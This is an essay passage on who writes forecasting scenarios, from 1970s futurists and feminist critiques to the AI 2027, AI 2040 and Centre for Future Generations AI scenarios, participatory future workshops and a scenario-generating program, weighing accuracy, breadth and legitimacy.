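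Kahn was speaking at the opening press conference when Wilma Scott Heide, a former president of the National Organization for Women, walked onto the stage uninvited. She was protesting that the organisers had excluded women from the planning and the list of main speakers. They tried to push her off the stage, but she finished speaking and the onlookers applauded. That night a women's caucus formed and persuaded the organisers to add a woman as a main speaker the next morning. They chose Hazel Henderson, a largely self-taught economist who advised Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

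The reporter is unreliable on some details. He describes the writer Paul Goodman roaming the halls, but Goodman had died in 1972. He also dates the Society's founding to 1968, whereas Dator and The Christian Science Monitor's *Futurists take a sober look forward and a critical look back* (1984) give 1966. The protest would have been in character for Heide, since the feminist newspaper *off our backs* quoted her in 1973 as saying that every public policy needed feminist analysis. Henderson's later standing in the Society also fits the story. She spoke at its 1984 assembly, and Di Berardo's *Tribute to Hazel Henderson* (2022) mentions her service on its board. But none of this confirms that anyone pushed Heide, or the exact words of Henderson's speech.

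Heide was protesting against the Society, and Kahn only happened to be speaking at the time. Henderson's speech went further and challenged the authority of experts in general. According to the reporter, she wanted to open up how people made decisions and expose the values hidden in methods that claimed to be value-free, and had no interest in developing strategies and scenarios. She said experts were essential to the debate but had to recognise where their competence ended and "where their values carry no more weight than those of any other citizen".

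This distinction applies well to Hudson's plan for the Amazon. An engineer is the right person to estimate how far a dam would raise the river, but has no special standing to decide whether the electricity is worth submerging the city of Itacoatiara.

For *AI 2040* too, technical knowledge helps to judge whether auditors could find hidden chips and how soon cheaper hardware would make the controls fail, but it can't settle how much risk people should accept to have superintelligence in 2040 instead of later or never. According to Axios, the group thinks that people can slow superintelligence down but can't prevent it. If that is right, "never" isn't an option. But this forecast is about politics as much as technology, and someone who rejects it could support the plan's controls and still oppose building superintelligence at the end of it.

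### The feminist case against power-centred forecasting

The futures researcher Ivana Milojević saw the shortage of women as only the visible part of the problem. In *Feminism, Futures Studies and the Futures of Feminist Research* (1998), she draws on Patricia Huckle, who objected to the methods themselves. Someone has to pick the experts and the problem before a Delphi study or a scenario exercise begins, whereas Huckle thought women would prefer to work in small groups of equals on problems they had agreed on together. She argued that trend extrapolation and computer simulation were also biased, because they could use only statistics that someone had thought worth collecting.

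In an encyclopedia entry, Milojević (2000) describes a field preoccupied with rising powers and new machines. She mentions national "Year 2000" studies on strategy and images of factories that produce babies. This fairly describes much of Kahn and Wiener's book, though she does not single it out. She writes that women who study the future rarely reject technology but tend to pay more attention to human relationships and to people without power.

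She also objects to extending trends on practical grounds, because women would wait hundreds or thousands of years for equality if the future were only more of the same. She therefore prefers backcasting, in which people imagine the future they want and work out how it could have come about. The Bariloche researchers had a similar reason for starting from a goal. Her argument shows that extrapolation is a poor way to plan a change, but an extrapolation that is unwelcome to women could still be accurate.

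Huckle's point about statistics is a more serious criticism of Hudson because it identifies a way for a forecast to go wrong. Suppose one partner earns $10,000 and the other does housework and childcare that would cost $6,000 to buy. National income includes only the $10,000. The second partner then takes a job at $8,000, and the couple pays a previously unemployed person $6,000 to take over the work at home. Recorded income rises by 140 per cent, from $10,000 to $24,000. If the unpaid work is included, output rises by only 50 per cent, from $16,000 to $24,000. Kahn and Wiener measured progress by recorded income per head, so their figures could exaggerate how much better off people would be in a country where many women took jobs.

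A forecaster who had run a household might have been quicker to notice that national income leaves out unpaid housework. But men could notice it too. The economist A. C. Pigou had pointed out decades earlier that national income falls when a man marries his housekeeper. Anyone who looked could have found this out in 1967, so the sex of a panel's members would not have determined whether it corrected the figures.

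The peace researcher Elise Boulding, whom Dator quotes at length, explained the difference between men's and women's visions mainly by experience. Women had spent more of their lives in the household and less in the public places where men made grand designs. She added that men and women were perhaps more alike than different, and that many women accepted the visions of conquest held by the men around them. Milojević also questions her own side, asking whether feminist researchers are an elite who represent only themselves. On this view, adding a few women to a panel would not be enough if they had the same careers and habits of thought as the men.

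### Who wrote the AI scenarios, and whom they asked

The AI Futures Project started in Berkeley, California, in October 2024. The authors' published biographies cover their training and careers, so readers can compare what they have worked on. The biographies don't cover race, class or upbringing, so they can't be used for a count like Dator's.

Kokotajlo worked on scenario planning as a governance researcher at OpenAI. Larsen, the lead author of *AI 2040*, did safety research at MIRI before founding the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation. Lifland worked on Elicit, an AI research assistant, and co-founded Sage, which builds interactive explanations of AI. Dean studied computer science at Harvard and specialises in forecasting the supply of AI chips.

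These four wrote *AI 2027* with the blogger Scott Alexander. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum also names them as authors, along with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt, whom the group had thanked for reviewing *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project describes Halstead as an AI capabilities forecaster who is finishing a mathematics degree at MIT. He and Dean both held fellowships at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Larsen's advocacy work has presumably taught him something about Washington, but none of the biographies mentions a career in diplomacy, manufacturing, trade unions or elected office.

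Although *AI 2027* has five authors, the AI Futures Project says hundreds of people reviewed the text, and it thanks 79 of them by name. Few think tanks ask so many people to critique a draft. Those thanked include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the economist Anton Korinek, the philosopher William MacAskill and Gary Marcus, who later criticised the scenario in public. Congressional staffers, journalists and researchers from the leading AI companies have also played in the group's wargames.

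But many of these people already worked together or on the same questions. Epoch AI's *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* lists Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Miles Brundage as research advisers to Epoch, which studies trends in AI. Cotra and Brundage both reviewed *AI 2027*. Nikola Jurkovic reviewed the scenario and co-wrote its timelines forecast. When Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the experts who commented, they name two fields, AI governance and technical AI work.

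The overlap extends to Europe. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios, including "Plateau" and "Big AI". Daan Juijn was one of the 79 reviewers of *AI 2027*, and the Centre says it gathered informal feedback by contacting other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. The two sets of scenarios differ too much for one to have been copied from the other. But where they agree, for instance that fast progress leaves Europe with little influence, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two groups had had no contact.

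### From the author to the error

An argument is not wrong because of who makes it. Dator calls *The Limits to Growth* the most earth-shaking publication of the 1970s about the future, and gives Donella Meadows most of the credit for it. It had a woman as its leading author and opposed Kahn's optimism, yet economists of very different views found serious faults in it. A critic who thinks the similarity of a group's members damaged its forecast needs to explain how.

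One possible mechanism is that nobody challenges the assumptions that everybody shares. The social scientist Scott Page popularised an identity that shows how this can make a group's forecast less accurate. The squared error of the group's average forecast equals the average squared error of its members' forecasts minus the variance of those forecasts.

Suppose, with invented dates, that an AI milestone will arrive in 2032. Three like-minded forecasters predict 2027, 2028 and 2029, so their average is 2028, four years too early. Three others predict 2027, 2031 and 2041, so their average is 2033, only one year too late. The second group's individual forecasts are worse, with an average squared error of about 35.7 against 16.7. But they also differ more from each other, with a variance of about 34.7 against 0.7. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives the squared error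 of the group's average, which is 1 for the second group and 16 for the first.

The benefit comes from errors in opposite directions. If the like-minded three recruit somebody who says 2020, the group becomes more diverse, but its average moves to 2026 and becomes less accurate. The variance must also be in the predictions themselves, and people of different sexes or nationalities who have read the same papers may predict the same thing. Page and the economist Lu Hong went further in 2004 with computer models in which a varied team of problem-solvers beat a team of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson later disputed their mathematics, and simulated problem-solvers are weak evidence about people who write scenarios.

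*AI 2040* shows some sign of shared assumptions. One reader in the forum thread wondered whom the scenario was for, since politicians neither know nor care what acausal trade is. Acausal trade is a kind of cooperation between agents who can't communicate but can predict each other's reasoning. Philosophers of AI have discussed the idea for years, so the authors may have stopped noticing how strange it sounds. But the complaint is about whether the scenario will persuade anyone, not whether it is true. Kokotajlo, at least, is aware of this problem. He told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that would probably not listen.

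Scenario writers can also overlook a question because none of them knows enough to ask it. In the January 2027 section of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain pays billions of dollars for people to record themselves carrying out long tasks, and trains Agent-2 on the recordings. *AI 2027* mentions these workers only in passing. Somebody who had done such work might have asked who they are, where they live, and what would happen if they organised or did the job badly on purpose. A strike might set Agent-2 back by a month, which matters in a race this close. Or OpenBrain might replace the workers within days, or manage without them by using more of the synthetic data it already produces. The scenario does not discuss this, so readers cannot tell which would happen.

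Having many reviewers helps less when they come from the same circle, because they are likely to share errors. Suppose a hundred reviewers estimate the same date and their errors are equally large on average. If the errors are independent, averaging the estimates cuts the typical error to a tenth. If any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts it only to about 0.71 of its original size, and two independent reviewers would do about as well. The correlation among the reviewers of *AI 2027* is unknown, though Marcus's inclusion suggests that it was well below 1. But his inclusion shows only that the authors heard his objections, since they decided which comments to accept.

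The same uncertainty applies to Hudson, since no more varied group made a rival list in 1967. A mixed panel might have thought of the women's movement, but it might equally have shared Hudson's confidence about programmed dreams.

### What insiders know

Defenders of a small expert group reply that outsiders lack the group's knowledge, and that this knowledge matters more than variety. The best evidence for this is the forecast Kokotajlo published in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that it got many things wrong, but more than a year before ChatGPT came out, it predicted training runs costing $100 million and models that improve their answers by reasoning at length. Astral Codex Ten observes that a reader who missed the date could take it for a slightly garbled history of the following years.

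The forecast also predicted sweeping American controls on chip exports, a political decision. Someone who understood how much AI depended on a few chip factories was more likely to foresee that governments would fight over them. Technical knowledge can therefore improve a political forecast, which critics of technology-led scenarios rarely concede.

Generalists have not always done better. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, forecasters with excellent general records gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI specialists gave it about 9 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so both forecasts were much too low, though the specialists' was closer.

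Alexander calls the *AI 2040* team "the best AI forecasters alive" on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote *AI 2027* with four of its six members, so this is a friend's opinion, but there is separate evidence of Lifland's skill. Lifland has ranked first and later second on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. But a leaderboard can only score questions whose answers are known, and nobody yet knows what voters, unions or foreign governments would do during an intelligence explosion. Lifland's record is a reason to trust his care with probabilities, but it doesn't mean he has come across all the relevant facts.

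Insiders also have trouble sharing what they know. While Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, he was not free to speculate much in public, and the promised sequel to his 2021 forecast appeared only after he left. Outsiders who want to dispute an insider's estimate of how fast AI is improving may therefore be unable to see the evidence behind it.

Kokotajlo wants AI companies to publish "everything but the model weights" so that outside groups can check their work. People at these companies know their own technology better than anyone, but that doesn't protect them from mistakes they all share. For the same reason, outsiders should check his group's claim that Congress and the courts would be too slow to intervene in the *AI 2027* scenario. Congressional staffers know more about that than AI researchers do, and some have played the wargame, but it starts too late in the scenario to test the claim.

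## Whether wider participation produces better scenarios

Since the 1960s, critics of narrow authorship have proposed much the same remedy, which is to let more people write the scenarios. Whether this makes the scenarios better depends on the standard. Scenarios can be judged by their accuracy, meaning how closely events follow them, or by the range of futures they cover as a set. They can also be judged by their usefulness, since a scenario that never comes true may still lead somebody to a better decision, and by their legitimacy, meaning whether the people whose future is at stake had a say in describing it.

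An exercise can do well on accuracy and badly on representing the people it affects, or the reverse. An economist can correctly predict that a town's factory will close without consulting anyone who works there. If the workers meet to decide what should replace the factory, their plan has a better claim to represent the town, but it may contain no forecast.

### Jungk's future workshops

Jungk had attacked forecasters for serving governments and armies, and he wanted ordinary people to be able to do more than object. He and Norbert Müllert developed the future workshop, a meeting in which people with a shared problem work out the future they want. *Future Workshops*, from the Robert Jungk Bibliothek in Salzburg, states the aim as turning "the affected into the involved". It dates the first workshops to the early 1960s, while Participedia's *Future Workshop* places the method's development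 in the 1970s. Both could be right if Jungk experimented for some years before settling on a procedure.

The organisers first explain the rules and the timetable. In the critique phase, participants list everything they dislike about the present situation. *Criticise your utopia* (2022), a manual for workshops on digital technology from the Berlin research institute HIIG, tells them to start from their own concerns. In the fantasy or utopia phase, they imagine a future without these problems and set practical objections aside. In the last phase, they return to those objections, check which ideas could work and plan how to carry them out.

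Suppose a group of nurses complains that scheduling software changes their shifts overnight. In the fantasy phase, they might imagine a hospital where nurses draw up their own rota. In the last phase, they might settle for a rule that nobody can change a shift with less than two weeks' notice, and decide who will take it to management. Aalborg University's *Future Workshop*, a guide for students, says that experts and novices meet "with the same rights". A software engineer in the room could explain what the program can do, but could not dismiss the nurses' complaint as unimportant.

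Participants in such a workshop choose a goal instead of predicting an outcome, so accuracy is the wrong standard for judging it. The evidence for its other merits is mostly conceptual. In *Transformative learning through Robert Jungk's "Future Workshop"*, Bayer argues that the method meets many of theorists' conditions for learning that changes a person's outlook, such as questioning a problem critically and planning together. Bayer works at the Jungk library, so this is a sympathetic assessment, and it concerns what participants learn more than what happens afterwards. The workshop has a stronger claim to legitimacy, but only for the people who take part. The nurses' rule, for example, might suit the nurses very well but leave patients short of staff.

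### A federation for the whole world

Jungk and Galtung also wanted an international body to challenge establishment futurology. Futurists from several countries created the World Futures Studies Federation over two meetings, the Bucharest conference of 1972 and one in Paris in 1973. They meant it to serve the whole world, but at first its members saw the world mainly from European and American perspectives. Its first two presidents were de Jouvenel, a Frenchman, and Galtung, a Norwegian. The Moroccan economist Mahdi Elmandjra became president in 1977.

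Communist governments decided which Eastern Europeans could attend, so those who came generally had official approval. Even they could get into trouble, as the threat to Bestuzhev-Lada shows. Delegates who had to defend party doctrine did not necessarily add independent opinions, so a count of the countries present would have greatly overstated the range of views that anyone could express.

### How the Centre for Future Generations chose its futures

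The most systematic attempt to widen the range of AI scenarios comes from the Centre for Future Generations, which produced five scenarios with two endings each. The centre says its team included people with experience of foresight work in the EU, along with its own senior fellows. The team worked from August 2024 to April 2025.

The team began with 25 factors that could change major policy decisions and cut them to nine that were as independent as possible. These included whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether one developer leads by a year or more, and whether at least twenty countries and regions sign a binding safety agreement. Treating each factor as true or false gives 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into ten draft stories, which it later revised.

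This procedure makes some of the authors' assumptions unusually easy to see. For example, CFG ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it thought governments would not treat AI as a security priority until that research was automated. That rule removes 128 of the 512 combinations. Yet governments can also race because they expect automation. In *AI 2027*, China nationalises its AI research in mid-2026, before AI has made anybody's research three times faster.

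CFG also considered a public backlash, which it defined as more than 70 per cent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. It recognised that a backlash could stop companies from building larger models and make a treaty more likely. But it left backlash out of its nine factors because backlash works through others on the list, and it left out mass unemployment because that results from what AI can do. Both decisions make sense if the nine factors are meant to be independent, but they mean that the team did not systematically vary two of the things that critics of technology-led scenarios most want to see varied. Backlash does appear in the stories. In the ending called "Decentralised mayhem", people protest in major capitals after hackers misuse an open model, but by then nobody can take the model back.

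CFG sought advice from experts in academia, civil society and government, and excluded people with direct ties to the industry. It says it consulted twenty experts, though its appendix names eighteen. They came from organisations such as RAND, Epoch AI and the Tony Blair Institute, and included specialists in Chinese AI policy and American national security. Those formally consulted also included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. CFG used that project's estimates of computing power as an upper limit for most of its own. The panel was broader than the five-person team that wrote *AI 2027*, but it still consisted of people who study AI or policy for a living.

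The experts read a first draft in September 2024 and discussed it in November, and some sent further comments until April. CFG had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict. Reviewers suggested that the powers might stay rivals for years without fighting directly, so the team wrote both endings. When Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive models, the team responded by rewriting one ending of its fastest scenario so that more companies and countries were developing advanced AI.

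The added arms-race ending is good evidence that consultation can widen the range of a set of scenarios, but we can learn little from it about their accuracy. Accuracy is also hard to score because CFG chose not to attach probabilities to its scenarios. It thought policymakers would learn more from taking each possibility seriously than from arguing about which was most likely.

### Who can stop AI in the two sets of stories

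The most useful difference between the two projects is who can stop or redirect AI development. In *AI 2027*, ten members of an oversight committee hold that power, and OpenBrain never runs out of investors.

In CFG's "A bright winter", investors halt the race for larger models, as the committee might have done. The leading company trains a model with five times as much computing power as any previous public model, but the result is only slightly better. AI shares collapse, funding disappears and the race ends without anyone deciding to end it. In "Big AI", a series of deepfake crises in 2027 pushes the United States towards restricting open models, and investors demand closed ones. In one of the endings that follow, "Silicon blackmail", a few firms become so dominant that even governments may be unable to challenge them. In "Diplomacy", a major AI accident sharply slows the growth of the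 largest training runs, and in "Hot war", an invasion of Taiwan does the same by disrupting the supply of chips.

An official who had read only *AI 2027* would have no plan for a crash in AI investment, so the extra stories could be useful. But the investors' power, like Europe's role in these stories, depends on slow progress. Investors have time to lose patience only if progress disappoints them, and in CFG's "Loss of control" the AIs drive the growth of computing power in the final two years. Ordinary citizens don't gain much direct influence either. They matter mostly when they frighten politicians or stop buying things, which gives them more influence than they have in *AI 2027* but much less than Jungk had in mind.

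### Stories by people outside the field

Researchers in computing have recently begun to let non-specialists write scenarios. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed 59 papers from the previous ten years that used scenarios to explore new technologies. Non-experts wrote the scenarios alone in 20 per cent of the papers and with experts in another 27 per cent. The papers had five main purposes, including finding out what people need, helping marginalised groups to imagine technology, and anticipating risks. None of the five was to check whether earlier scenarios had come true, so these papers provide little evidence about accuracy.

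It is better at showing whether outsiders think of different things. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It*, compared stories by 50 ordinary citizens and 50 legal professionals, with half of each group in the EU and half in the United States. In spring 2025 each participant wrote about how generative AI might affect a legal dispute five years later, drawing on personal or professional experience. They had to spend at least 25 minutes on it and could not use a language model. (Nineteen people withdrew their stories after the researchers asked about signs that an AI had written them.)

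The professionals described more uses of AI than the citizens did. Kieslich and colleagues sorted the uses into six kinds, from legal research to judging a case, and counted each kind once per story, which gave totals of 94 for the professionals and 66 for the citizens. Twelve professionals, but no citizens, wrote about AI managing a law firm's cases. This is unsurprising, since few people outside a law firm know how it assigns its work.

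The citizens focused more on what the people affected would experience. They wrote more often about losing human contact, especially in Europe, and raised concerns that professionals had not put first, such as advice too vague to act on. One European citizen imagined a platform that had learned from the internal documents of large Portuguese law firms. It offered wealthy clients better strategies and rushed poorer clients through, because the firms had always treated poorer clients as a burden. A regulator could investigate that mechanism, and thinking of it required no technical training.

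However, the two groups mentioned almost the same number of risks, 50 for the citizens and 51 for the professionals, counting each of five broad kinds once per story. The gap between European and American professionals was much larger, at 30 to 21. Kieslich and colleagues treat all these differences only as trends, because the groups were small and the study was qualitative.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) suggests the same thing. Academic AI experts and members of the public rated 71 short scenarios about AI. The two groups differed on every measure, including risk and benefit, but the differences were generally small. The study did not cover people from outside Europe, who might have differed more. Rating ready-made scenarios also gave participants no chance to raise subjects the researchers had overlooked.

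Workshops give them that chance, on a smaller scale. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) draws on three workshops about AI agents, held in 2024 and 2025 with 8, 6 and 43 participants. Members of the public, including priests, journalists and retirees, made up stories about how an agent might help or harm a particular community. For *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), managers and workers met in the same two-hour sessions and spent fifteen minutes writing about AI copies of managers. The organisers gave everybody a turn to speak and rotated whether managers or workers went first, because a worker may hesitate to contradict a manager. Inviting more people is therefore not enough, since they may adjust their stories to match if the senior people speak first.

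Agreement can also hide a minority's view. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) drew on Jungk's workshops and asked participants to imagine a desirable world ten years ahead, then plan how to reach it. The organisers did not seek consensus because they thought it tends to suppress conflicting interests. This preserves a wider range of futures but leaves a decision-maker with several plans and no indication of which the group would accept.

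### From citizens' ideas to a decision

One project has tried to turn lay opinion into something policymakers could use. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), members of the public read scenarios about the harm generative AI could do in the news media and proposed who should do what about it. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) searched for good combinations of these proposals. The 31 proposals for addressing political manipulation alone allow just over two billion combinations.

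The researchers gave each combination a score, F = αM − βC + γD, where M is the expected reduction in harm, C is the cost and D is public support. The policymaker chooses the weights α, β and γ. The researchers estimated the costs themselves. To measure support, they multiplied lay people's ratings of a proposal's urgency (1 to 3) by their ratings of how far they agreed with it (1 to 7). Making news publishers disclose their use of AI scored 2.82 × 7 = 19.74 for support and had a low estimated cost. Having the government take legal action against news organisations that spread fake news scored 2.4 × 5.8 = 13.92 for support, but at least one researcher judged it legally or technically unworkable.

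The example shows a sensible division of labour, in which the public proposes and ranks while specialists check feasibility. But GPT-4 wrote the original scenarios that citizens responded to. A language model that the researchers had aligned with lay people's ratings also estimated how much harm each combination would prevent, so M measures perceived rather than actual harm. Barnett and colleagues offer the results as a starting point for deliberation, and do not show that anybody has made a better decision because of them.

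None of these studies gives participants any power over what happens next, which limits the studies' legitimacy. The fifty citizens in the legal study were users of a survey website who earned €10 each, and nobody had chosen them to represent anyone, but they did write the stories themselves. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) criticises two optimistic essays about AGI in which poor and sick people appear only as grateful recipients of progress and have no part in defining it. The four billion adults who would receive $1,200 a year in *AI 2040* are in much the same position.

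### Variety from a machine

A computer can produce a wide range of scenarios without additional authors. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, October 2026) describes a program that does this. An analyst writes down the actors, what each one wants, and what must be true before each event can happen. The program searches for chains of events up to a set length. It rejects a chain if an actor does something for no reason or if the chain ends the way people conventionally expect. It keeps one story for each distinct outcome and does not rank them by likelihood, so it does not favor familiar futures.

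The program is partly a response to doubts about ordinary scenario workshops. Planners hope that writing several scenarios will counter biases such as tunnel vision and anchoring (staying too close to one's first assumption). Abdelwahed and colleagues, citing a review of earlier reviews, call the evidence for this "mixed". That is a problem for both Kahn's defenders and advocates of participation, who take for granted that the exercise loosens people's assumptions.

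In one test, the program started from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, each at war or at peace, which gives 2^15, or 32,768, possible combinations. With at most five events per story, the program found eight outcomes, and five of the pairs were at war in at least one of them. By the start of 2026, three of those five pairs had gone to war (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten had.

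The result is promising evidence on range but weaker evidence on accuracy. Five pairs picked at random would have included all three wars only about 2 per cent of the time. But an informed reader of the news in 2021 would have done far better than random, since Russia and Ukraine were already in conflict, and Abdelwahed and colleagues published the test after the wars had happened. The stories also needed seven events, rather than five, to show the Russian war and the American strikes on Iran under way together, as they were in June 2025.

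A second test, on shipping, shows that the program can't use options missing from its model. When drought reduced traffic through the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some of its cargo across Panama by rail. The program also diverted ships, but around the southern end of South America, because nobody had put a railway into the model. Abdelwahed and colleagues admit that the stories reflect every choice the analyst makes. Someone who worked at the canal might well have mentioned the railway, so a program like this makes it more important to ask outsiders what belongs in the model. Neither test was about AI, where analysts would also have to specify what a superintelligence could do.

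### What breadth costs

The best-known case of scenarios helping a decision did not involve wide participation. In the early 1970s, the planning group at the oil company Shell wrote a small number of stories for managers who would act on them. The stories ranged from uninterrupted growth to producer countries restricting supply. Abdelwahed and colleagues recount that when the embargo came in 1973, Shell's leaders had already thought through a disruption. This is a single success that people have retold for fifty years while leaving out the failures, but it does show that a scenario can be useful without being legitimate or broadly sourced.

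Wider participation also reduces detail. The hundred people in the legal study averaged about 48 minutes each, or 80 hours altogether. *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year of full-time work, or over 5,000 hours. A citizen with 48 minutes can describe an unfair platform, but has no time to work out how law firms, judges and legislators would respond to it, or how its owners would respond in turn. CFG faced a milder form of this problem. It had ten endings to write, so it deliberately left out most day-to-day disruption and changes in particular industries.

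Wider participation also makes scenarios less coherent. In some of the legal stories AI gives more accurate advice than people do, and in others it invents cases. Both possibilities are worth knowing about, but no reader can follow one set of causes through a hundred separate futures. A single team can insist that every event follow from the last one, which is how *AI 2027* arrived at the consequences of lie detectors.

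The two approaches could work in sequence. A small team could write the detailed story, then hand its turning points to people who know the relevant institutions, such as nurses or grid operators. They would rewrite what happens from there, and the team would check their versions for consistency. Somebody outside the team would have to decide which branches were believable, to keep the contest problem from returning.

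Whether such branches would be more accurate is an open question, but researchers could start to answer it in 2030. The stories that Kieslich and colleagues collected are set in that year, so researchers could then check which of the citizens' and professionals' expectations about AI in legal disputes had come true.
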